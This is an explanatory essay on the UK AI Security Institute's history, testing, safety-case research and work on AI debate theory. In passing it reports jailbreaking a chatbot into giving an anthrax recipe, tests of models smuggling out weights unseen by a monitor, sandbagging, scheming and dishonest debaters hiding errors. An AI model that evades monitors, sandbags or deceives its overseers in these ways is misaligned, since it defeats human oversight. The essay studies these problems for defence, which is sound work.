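# Why the UK AI Safety Institute does its own alignment and safety-case research

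## The institute, its research teams and the question they raise

The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, is a research organisation within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It is best known for testing frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. AISI also works on making AI systems safe, and some of that work is very different from testing. Its researchers have drawn up safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. They have also worked on the theory of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including research on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue against each other before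 a weaker judge. It is not obvious why a government department should do this kind of research, or why it chose these topics.

### From taskforce to institute

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. A New York Times report of May 2026, carried by The Indian Express, traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Sunak, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak remembered the three company heads saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. He announced the institute that November at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. The founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, appeared under the name of Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary.

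The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the institute but changed its name. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reports that Peter Kyle, the new Technology Secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, along with a team on the criminal misuse of AI. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that the new name better matched the priorities the institute had always had (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025).

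During 2026 AISI moved closer to the centre of government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and already an adviser to the Prime Minister, became vice-chair in September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She also became security adviser to an "AI Taskforce", which is separate from the 2023 taskforce. On 30 November AISI published its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), on the growing risks from AI. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, quotes the letter on current safety techniques: "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee the same day. In *We need to draw a line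 in the sand*, 10 Downing Street then promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered AI companies its help with independent evaluation of their models.

### Status, staff and money

AISI is not a regulator. It has no power to license a model, fine a company, stop a release or make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that its pre-deployment access, meaning its ability to test models before release, depends on developers' goodwill, and that only legislation could change this. They describe its current remit as that of a security research body.

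Accounts differ on how much the companies let the institute see. According to the New York Times report, AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train and build the top models. The AI Security Institute's *About* page claims "privileged access" to the companies' "development approaches". Both could be true if the access is partial or varies by company, but in either case the companies decide how much the institute sees.

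AISI has its own chair, advisory board and brand, but it appears to be part of the core department, in effect a research directorate, with accountability running from the permanent secretary through directors general to directors. This is inferred from DSIT's accounting officer system statement (DSIT, 2026), which lists the bodies that stand at some distance from the department and does not include AISI. Those listed include executive agencies such as the Met Office, public bodies such as the research funder UK Research and Innovation, and the communications regulator Ofcom. Several of them have a statute that guarantees some independence, or a board that oversees their work. If the inference is right, AISI has neither, and ministers can redirect it without asking Parliament for a new law.

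In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) gives the latest official figure of more than 100 technical staff, who had by then tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Two months later, the New York Times report put the whole workforce at roughly 100, which is hard to reconcile with the official count because AISI also has policy, operations and strategy teams. The newspaper describes recruits from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Those below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many recruits turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join.

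AISI's budget is about £66 million a financial year. It also has priority access to computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion and has raised more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* says the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025, while the New York Times report puts its government funding at £360 million without saying what period that covers. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised a further £120 million for testing, research and developing technical standards, but did not say over how many years, so £66 million remains the last firm annual figure. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, receives about $10 million a year. At the exchange rate in the New York Times report, AISI's annual budget is about $88 million, nearly nine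 times as much.

### Testing AI and making it safe

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (2025) divides the institute's work into "risks research" and "solutions research". Risks research is mostly measurement. When the New York Times reporter visited, four members of staff were trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused direct requests, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. AISI reports findings like this to the chatbot's developer, which tries to fix the fault. Other tests measure models' abilities. In one, models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in much less than the 20 hours a skilled human hacker would usually need.

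Some of AISI's tests measure what an AI system might do on its own initiative. AISI built a set of 50 tasks to test whether a system could copy itself across the internet. One task requires the system to smuggle out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, while doing a legitimate job and without a second AI system noticing. Such tests address the fear of loss of control, meaning an AI system pursuing harmful ends that people can no longer stop or correct.

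Solutions research tries to reduce the risks. It ranges from better safeguards against misuse, which are close to products that companies already sell, to alignment, where much of the work is still theoretical. A system that has learned to give answers its human raters like, whether or not they are true, is misaligned even if it is not hostile. Raters can catch this only if they can tell a good answer from a bad one, which they often cannot do for a long mathematical proof or a large piece of software. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. In one method, debate, two AI systems are each rewarded for winning, so each has an incentive to expose the other's errors to a judge who could not have found them alone. Whether this favours the truth is partly a mathematical question, which researchers approach through complexity theory, the study of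 how much computation a problem demands.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The setting matters because a model that is harmless as a writing assistant may be dangerous with unrestricted access to a company's servers. AISI classes safety cases as conceptual research, but under its agenda they also help the institute decide which experiments to do. Writing out the full argument shows which steps nobody can yet support.

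### The sequence of teams

Geoffrey Irving joined AISI from Google DeepMind as a research director in April 2024 and later became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave, Irving (2026) recalls that the institute started a Safety Case Team shortly after he arrived and later split it into several teams. At the start, safety cases took up roughly 80% of his technical advising. By the end, his specialised work was on alignment and took up 20%, and he spent the rest of his time across most of AISI's research teams.

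He explains the split by how well different risks are understood. For some, such as the use of chatbots to make biological weapons, developers agree on the threat and have safeguards in place, so AISI's researchers can try to break those safeguards. Loss of control is harder, because experts disagree about how plausible it is and what form it would take. One response is AI control, which means overseeing and restricting systems so that they do no serious harm even if they are somewhat misaligned. No developer was using such measures when AISI began this work, so its researchers had to invent the defences before attacking them, with one team defending and another attacking. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring systems of this type. Irving calls alignment "subtler still".

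AISI's website lists safeguards, control and alignment among its research areas, which suggests where the original team's work went. Irving does not date the split, but the Alignment Team existed by May 2025, when it published its own research agenda. That team does the work on debate and complexity theory. Work on safety cases continued after the safety cases team ended, and the institute's general agenda describes it as something researchers do across teams. Irving writes as a participant who led much of the work, and he describes how the research divided rather than why AISI took it up.

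### Two questions and four explanations

One question is why a government body researches how to make AI safe when it could limit itself to finding out how dangerous AI is. Part of the solutions research is easy to explain. People who spend their days breaking safeguards learn what a better safeguard would need, and the company whose model they broke can use their advice immediately. A theorem about debate is much less directly connected to testing. No company is waiting to use it, and the systems it concerns may not exist for years.

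The other question is why AISI chose debate, complexity theory and safety cases. Other alignment researchers study the internal workings of models, alter the data models learn from, or train them on written principles, and AISI could have chosen any of these approaches instead.

An answer to one question may not answer the other. A department might decide to pay for research on solutions and let the people it hired choose the methods. A researcher committed to debate could pursue it at a university or a company, so that commitment alone would not explain why a ministry paid for it. A fact about AISI can therefore be good evidence of why it does such research but no evidence of why it works on these topics.

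Four explanations are possible. Few people have defended any of them outright, and the case for each must rest partly on inference from official documents, dates and the careers of those involved.

- AI companies and universities left some safety research undone, and a public body stepped in to do it.
- The researchers whom AISI hired already had research programmes, and they carried on with them in government.
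- Ministers gave the institute a mandate that called for this research.
- AISI's dealings with AI companies, which it tests, advises and relies on for access to their models, pushed it towards research of its own.

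## How the institute builds safety cases

In August 2024 AISI announced a research programme on safety cases for AI models more advanced than any that then existed, with loss of control among its main concerns. Capability tests were enough to make a safety case for existing models, because none could cause the most severe harms. AISI expected stronger models to need other kinds of argument, and it wanted to start developing them well before anyone had to rely on them.

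AISI took its definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which requires the argument and its evidence to make a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case". Nobody could yet write such a case for a model much stronger than those of 2024, and AISI did not promise to. Its researchers write partial versions instead. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, distinguishes a safety case sketch, which is a best guess at the argument for one particular system, from a template, which is a rough argument that a developer can fill in for its own system. AISI prefers detailed guesses to general statements because readers can find flaws in detailed guesses more easily.

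### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim about an outcome. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who claims that its system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Showing that the developer followed good practice or ran the best available tests would not be enough, since the system could still be dangerous. Readers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

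The claim holds only within a stated scope. In the same example, the developer describes the model, how the public can use it and the safeguards around it. The developer also allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). If the model improves by more than that, the developer must write a new safety case.

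Sub-claims and arguments connect the top claim to the evidence. AISI's first template, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence and relies on two kinds of step. In decomposition, a developer breaks a claim into parts. The claim that a model poses no cyber risk might become one sub-claim for each way of using the model in an attack. This step is sound only if the list of attacks is complete. In substitution, the developer replaces a claim about the world with a claim about a test. For example, the claim that the model is poor at finding software vulnerabilities becomes the claim that it failed a particular set of exercises. That substitution is sound only if the exercises resemble real conditions.

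The notation shows each of these conditions in the diagram as a separate "side-claim", which needs evidence or must stand as an open assumption. The diagram can also include "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

### The cyber inability template

Goemans and his co-authors, from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote their template to support the single claim that deploying a given AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A complete safety case would also include similar claims about biological weapons, loss of control and other dangers. The template contains an inability argument, which is an argument that the model is too weak to cause the harm even without safeguards. According to AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, people already make this argument implicitly whenever they cite capability tests to show that a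 system is safe.

The developer first divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can test a model for a kind of attack nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the developer relies on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the safety case if something new turns up, and a procedure for taking the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues record two defeaters, that harm may come faster than the monitors can react and that developers have strong incentives to keep a model on the market.

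For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. The main example is a technical non-expert who uses the AI system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer only needs to test the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system that cannot help with the simplest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. In the example, the developer has to show that the system cannot raise the non-expert to the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

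Since nobody can check this by attacking real infrastructure, the developer chooses proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, which are easy to mark because the contestant must find a string of text hidden in a practice system. One set tests finding vulnerabilities and another tests exploiting them. The developer also has to set a threshold for each set, ideally by having real non-experts and apprentices attempt the exercises with only internet searches to help them. Volunteers may not try as hard as a criminal would, and Goemans and colleagues accept that the lack of reliable data of this kind makes an inability case less credible. They also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick exercises that the model does badly at.

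Then the developer runs the tests. The model may attempt the exercises alone, with some help from a supervisor, or as an assistant to a human participant. A low score means little if the testers did a poor job of bringing out the model's abilities, so the developer has to document what they tried. If the threat is a sophisticated attacker, the testers should give the model tools, refine the prompts and train it further on relevant examples, and stop only when more work brings little improvement. Even then, a hostile state with a private database of vulnerabilities might get better results from the model.

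A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of this. As a check, they suggested training the model on correct solutions, because they thought it could not keep hiding its ability during this training without a sudden jump in capability.

If the model scores below the threshold, the developer can argue back up the chain of claims. The model failed the exercises even though the testers tried hard to make it succeed, so it is poor at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and therefore cannot raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice. If it fails in the same way on the other easy risk models, it adds no unacceptable risk of conventional attacks, and monitoring deals with novel attacks. Each inference depends on a side-claim, and Goemans and colleagues leave some of these without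 evidence, including the claim that they have identified all the main ways a test could understate a model's abilities.

### After models completed the simulated attack

When it released the template, AISI said that confidence in such an argument should fall as test scores approach the threshold. Small errors in the tests or in the threshold itself can determine whether the claim is true when scores are close to the threshold, but they do not matter when scores are far below it.

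By the spring of 2026, models were scoring well on much harder tasks than those in the template. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI had also built its 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, "The Last Ones", because capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, while a real attack requires many in sequence. The simulation runs from the first reconnaissance to full control of the network.

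The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that one version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated cyberattack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

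Ten attempts are too few to show with much confidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview is better than the older one. This hardly matters for an inability argument, because the developer has to show that the model cannot do the task, and a few successes prove that it can. The simulation measures what a model does by itself on a practice network, whereas the template concerns how a model might help an unskilled person attack real infrastructure. But a developer would find it hard to argue that a model which takes over a corporate network unaided would be of no use to a beginner. The cyber inability argument has failed for models of this strength, although a developer could still make an inability argument for a weaker model or a different kind of harm.

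The rapid improvement in models' cyber capabilities makes the problem worse. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks a model could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. At one doubling every 4.7 months, tasks become almost six times as long in a year, so a developer who wanted an inability argument to stay valid for a year would have to leave a margin of that size between the model's scores and the threshold.

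Once a model is capable of the harm, a developer has two broad safety arguments left: that safeguards or restrictions will stop the harm, or that the model would not try to cause it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* notes agreement in the field on the order of arguments, which is inability, then control, then alignment.

Each step up is harder to support with evidence. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, can measure how well safeguards hold against human users. But a model working against its developers could deliberately underperform on the tests or try to get round the safeguards. AISI's researchers published a sketch of a safety case for AI control in January 2025. A sketch based on debate followed in May, and AISI's *Safety Cases* page dates the example for safeguards against misuse to 5 June 2025.

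This progression gives a testing body one reason to research solutions. Once tests show that a model can do harm, more tests of the same kind cannot show that it is safe, so someone has to work out what would. AISI gave roughly this reason in August 2024. It explains an interest in safeguards, control and alignment in general, but not why a government should do the work or why AISI chose debate over other approaches to alignment.

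### The example for safeguards against misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) covers a case where an inability argument no longer works. Three of its six authors worked at AISI. In its example, a developer has an AI assistant that, without safeguards, would give real help to someone planning large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the expected harm stays below a fixed threshold.

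The attacker in this example has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer has trained the assistant to refuse harmful requests, and separate programs screen both the requests and the answers. The developer also checks the identity of account holders, bans those who keep making suspicious requests and reports the worst cases to the police. It pays people who report jailbreaks (methods of getting round the safeguards) and updates its models every 24 hours to block them.

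To measure how much these obstacles slow an attacker down, experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers the likely routes to the harm. Red team members then try to get useful answers from the protected assistant. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. The result for each member is a curve showing the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent on evasion.

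Bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer measures their effect separately. Members of the main red team keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their scores. A second red team finds out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extends them into a single trend.

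A curve of this kind does not say how dangerous the assistant is. For that the developer needs what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which rests on an estimate of how long people are willing to spend on an attempt and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. The annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t, and f(t) describes how the time people invest varies from one attempt to another. The developer works out R for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the uplift, the risk that the assistant adds.

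The red team's results enter through p(t). Let Q be the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day to an assistant without safeguards, and let E(r) be the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. Then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

With safeguards, the novice reaches the same chance of success, but later. Suppose that a novice makes 10 requests a day and needs 300, which takes 30 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 90 as on day 30 without them. Many people would have given up by then, so fewer attempts succeed.

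Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They admit that some are false but believe that a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution:

- A novice needs at least two weeks to succeed.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they occur evenly over the year.
- Attempts are independent of one another.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
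- Novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and merely spend more time on evasion.
- Novices aim for a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing much from more.

The second and third would fail if, for example, news of one successful attack inspired others.

Safeguards can also weaken after release, when far more people are looking for ways around them. The developer therefore keeps the red team working and commits to correcting the problem within one month if the estimated risk is on course to cross the threshold, restricting access to the assistant if necessary. To test whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. With their example figures, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to carry out an attempt. A month would be far too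 slow for a harm that takes only a few days to cause, and they leave that problem open.

The paper's equations make its argument look more exact than it is, and the paper itself describes the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs. In the outline of the safety case, expert judgement is the only evidence for the claims that the harmful requests are representative and that the uplift model's inputs are cautious. The outline also contains an inability argument. The developer has to assume that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as after release, partly because current models do not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably. This argument would weaken as models improve. AISI had predicted in 2024 that arguments from safeguards would usually depend on some claim about inability.

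### Criticisms of the method

Some critics in the industries that already use safety cases think they give false assurance, because an adequate one is so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, although practitioners mostly consider it effective.

Confirmation bias is one reason for the worry, since people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that those responsible for the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the outset that it was safe, since it had flown successfully for decades. The alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt has made a similar objection to safety cases for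 AI. He thinks writing them is bad for researchers' judgement and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

The usual reply is to bring in outsiders to find mistakes. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend challengers from outside the company with the explicit goal of finding flaws in its reasoning. AISI's recommended procedure also includes a red team, which can reject a safety case before it reaches the decision-maker.

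Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested this reply in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which examined an argument Google DeepMind had published about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. To do so, the model would need both situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and tests suggested that it lacked them. Six reviewers spent about one day a week on the case for three months and set out to show that the model was unsafe.

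The reviewers found that severe harm does not always require stealth. In 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and nobody had hidden anything. An AI system with access to an equally sensitive process might do as much damage through a single change that its overseers accepted. The reviewers also judged that the test results only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities in actual use.

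*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a similar objection to an inability argument about scheming, and describes how a fuller safety case fixed the gap by examining each route to harm in turn and adding controls. Outside review seems to find errors that can be corrected. But a single round of comments took about four months of one person's time, and the reviewers could do it only because Google DeepMind had chosen to publish. The reviewers do not know whether a faster review would fit the schedule of a company in a hurry to release a model.

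A separate problem is that each claim in AISI's cyber template is either true or false, while Goemans and colleagues noted that real developers would be more confident in some claims than in others. Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in a small part of the template with seven components. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Being 95% confident in each would give only about 70% confidence in the overall claim. A full safety case has many more than seven components, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach such high confidence in judgements about uncertain future events.

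They point out that their calculation applies to a chain of independent claims, all of which must be true. A developer could do better by supporting the same claim with several different arguments, so that if one failed, the others would still support it. A developer could also make a more modest claim, such as a limit on the probability of a given amount of damage. The misuse example does this by estimating expected harm. An estimate of risk is still different from confidence in that estimate, just as a forecast of sun is different from the forecaster's record of being right 19 times out of 20.

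The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case graded the strength of its evidence in words, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", and decided against publishing numerical scores because the necessary probabilities were too subjective. The two who did this work found it useful for their own thinking but did not find the results directly useful. AISI still lists how to quantify confidence as an open problem.

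Safety engineers also object that AISI's examples concentrate on the model and neglect the organisation that builds it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, accept that safety cases could be useful for AI, but they think AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. Engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from the start of a design until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument. AI safety cases mostly come at the end, when the developer tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues argue that the record of safety cases in other industries is no reason to expect them to work for AI unless researchers also carry over the techniques that made them work.

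This criticism counts especially against AISI's early work, because its researchers cited other industries' use of safety cases as a reason to try them. Their defence is that they never expected the whole method to transfer. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the existing literature gave them a foundation but did not necessarily suit frontier AI. AISI also stated that its template was a proof of concept and that a full safety case would need to cover matters such as the company's safety culture and staff training.

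Feakins and colleagues find the later work only slightly better. They read a paper by Benjamin Hilton of AISI and others as implying that arguments about organisational culture matter only for weak systems. They think the opposite may be true, because a company that builds a powerful and poorly understood system needs a sound organisation around it even more. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case similarly argued that no developer could justify releasing a system capable of severe harm by testing the product alone, and that the developer would also need evidence about its own processes and organisation.

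The argument in the misuse example depends on the developer correcting a dangerous deployment within one month, and the only evidence in the outline that it would do so is its own policy. Yet Goemans and colleagues had already listed the incentive to keep a model on the market as a defeater. The claim would be much stronger with evidence that the developer had restricted a profitable model before, or that someone inside the company had the authority to do so over the sales staff's objections.

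## How the institute works on debate and alignment theory

AISI's first detailed attempt to argue that a capable AI system would not try to cause harm relies on debate, a method Geoffrey Irving proposed with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei at OpenAI seven years earlier. Most of AISI's work on debate is mathematical. It concerns which rules would make honesty the winning strategy for an AI system, and how much a human judge would have to check.

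### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems see a question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a set limit, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one system's gain is the other's loss. Developers would use the game to train a system, which could then answer questions without a debate because it had been rewarded for answers that survive one.

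In the paper's example, Alice and Bob are asked where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can settle this narrow question about passports, even though they could not have compared every destination.

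Alice and Bob each pick the best available reply, so their debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, without listing everything that matters about beaches, prices and weather. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice cannot judge an expert's move but can count the score when two experts finish a game, and the result is evidence about who chose the better moves.

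The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while an opponent needs to find only one flaw. Irving and colleagues treated this as a claim to test in each setting.

They also used complexity theory to work out how much a weak judge could gain from debate. They replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Given one argument and no reply, this program can settle the questions in a class called NP, where every correct "yes" has a proof that the program can check. Given a debate between two perfect players, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE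 contains all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger, though nobody has proved it.

Counting prime numbers shows what the second debater adds. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below about a billion. She also states how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob, the second debater, says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does some addition and one primality test instead of testing about a billion numbers.

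Irving and colleagues called these results analogies and did not expect real AI systems to reach all of PSPACE. In their only experiment, which was small, two agents competed to sway the output of a program that identifies handwritten digits from a few pixels. Debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The pixels shown to the program were always accurate, whereas a human judging an argument about physics may hear false statements.

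The proof also assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob can say which half of the range is wrong only if he can count the primes himself. Real AI systems have limited computing power, and experiments with people soon showed how a liar could exploit such limits.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Writeup* describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tested debate at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, using people in place of AI systems. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who did not. One honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. A typical question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because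 they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, not just a small but statistically significant one.

At first the debaters wrote freely, and the dishonest ones dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The researchers then required debaters to focus on one claim at a time. Dishonest debaters responded by using ambiguous wording and later claiming to have meant whatever suited them, so the researchers added cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier copy of the opponent that does not know how the argument has developed since. This is easy with AI systems, but people could only approximate it.

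Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for what *Debate update* calls the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could make a long argument containing an error that neither side could find. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but could not say where the argument failed.

Barnes and Christiano describe how to build such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right but has only about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues for that claim, then picks another. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that five of them are all true is only about 3%. The debater therefore probably has some false assumptions to build on, without knowing which they are.

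Suppose a dishonest debater splits a claim into 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. A judge who checks one step at random catches the error 1% of the time. Checking ten steps raises this to 10%, and the judge is certain to find the error only by checking all 100, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. If the judge checks one step and the dishonest debater wins whenever that step is true, training rewards the dishonest argument 99 times for each time it punishes the argument.

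The judge cannot just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be equally long. In the physics debates, two honest arguments had each reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. To favour the honest side, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim. It also doesn't help for the honest debater to insist that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

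Irving and others had raised the general problem in theory several years earlier. The new finding from the experiments was that people could create such arguments for every physics question the researchers studied. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust only arguments that were small enough to search for errors or robust enough to hold up despite a few. Irving, who had left AISI and co-founded the research organisation Resolution, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution.

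### Doubly-efficient debate

One way to avoid the problem is to make the first debater write everything down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras took this approach in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), while all three were at Google DeepMind. "Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge have a manageable amount of work.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors proved that the honest side can always win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is. In the example with 100 steps, Bob predicts how a person would judge each step, then directs the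 judge to the false one.

People do not always agree, so a second version of the method uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge's side asks a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

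Small errors in Alice's probabilities could still add up. If each is wrong by a thousandth, no sample of reasonable size would reveal it, but over 1,000 steps the errors might change the answer. The proof therefore assumes a limit, K, on how sensitive the answer is to such errors. If each judgement's probability changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgements required grows with K². With the constants in the published protocol, even a K of 1 requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The theorem shows that this number does not grow with the length of the argument, but it does not establish that collecting so many judgements is practical.

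The main restriction is that people must be able to check Alice's full reasoning, given enough time. An AI system might reach an answer by a short route that would take an impossibly long argument to explain in human terms. Barnes and Christiano had similarly found that human experts can be justifiably confident about far more than they can prove to a layperson step by step, because much of what they know comes from experience.

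Whether the judge needs a second debater is a mathematical question. A well-known theorem in complexity theory shows that a polynomial-time judge can settle any PSPACE question by interrogating a single powerful system. But this method requires an exact definition of the right answer, and can fail when the answer depends on a "black box" such as human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used competition between two debaters to get round this. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead extends single-system methods to computations that consult a black box.

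### Prover-estimator debate

At AISI, Irving returned to the harder case, in which nobody writes out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. They play as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
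2. Alice splits the question into a few subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
4. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge.

At the start, Alice earns a reward if her answer matches one drawn at random according to Bob's first probability. In each round, she gains if Bob's new estimates contradict his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction. In the last round, the human's judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

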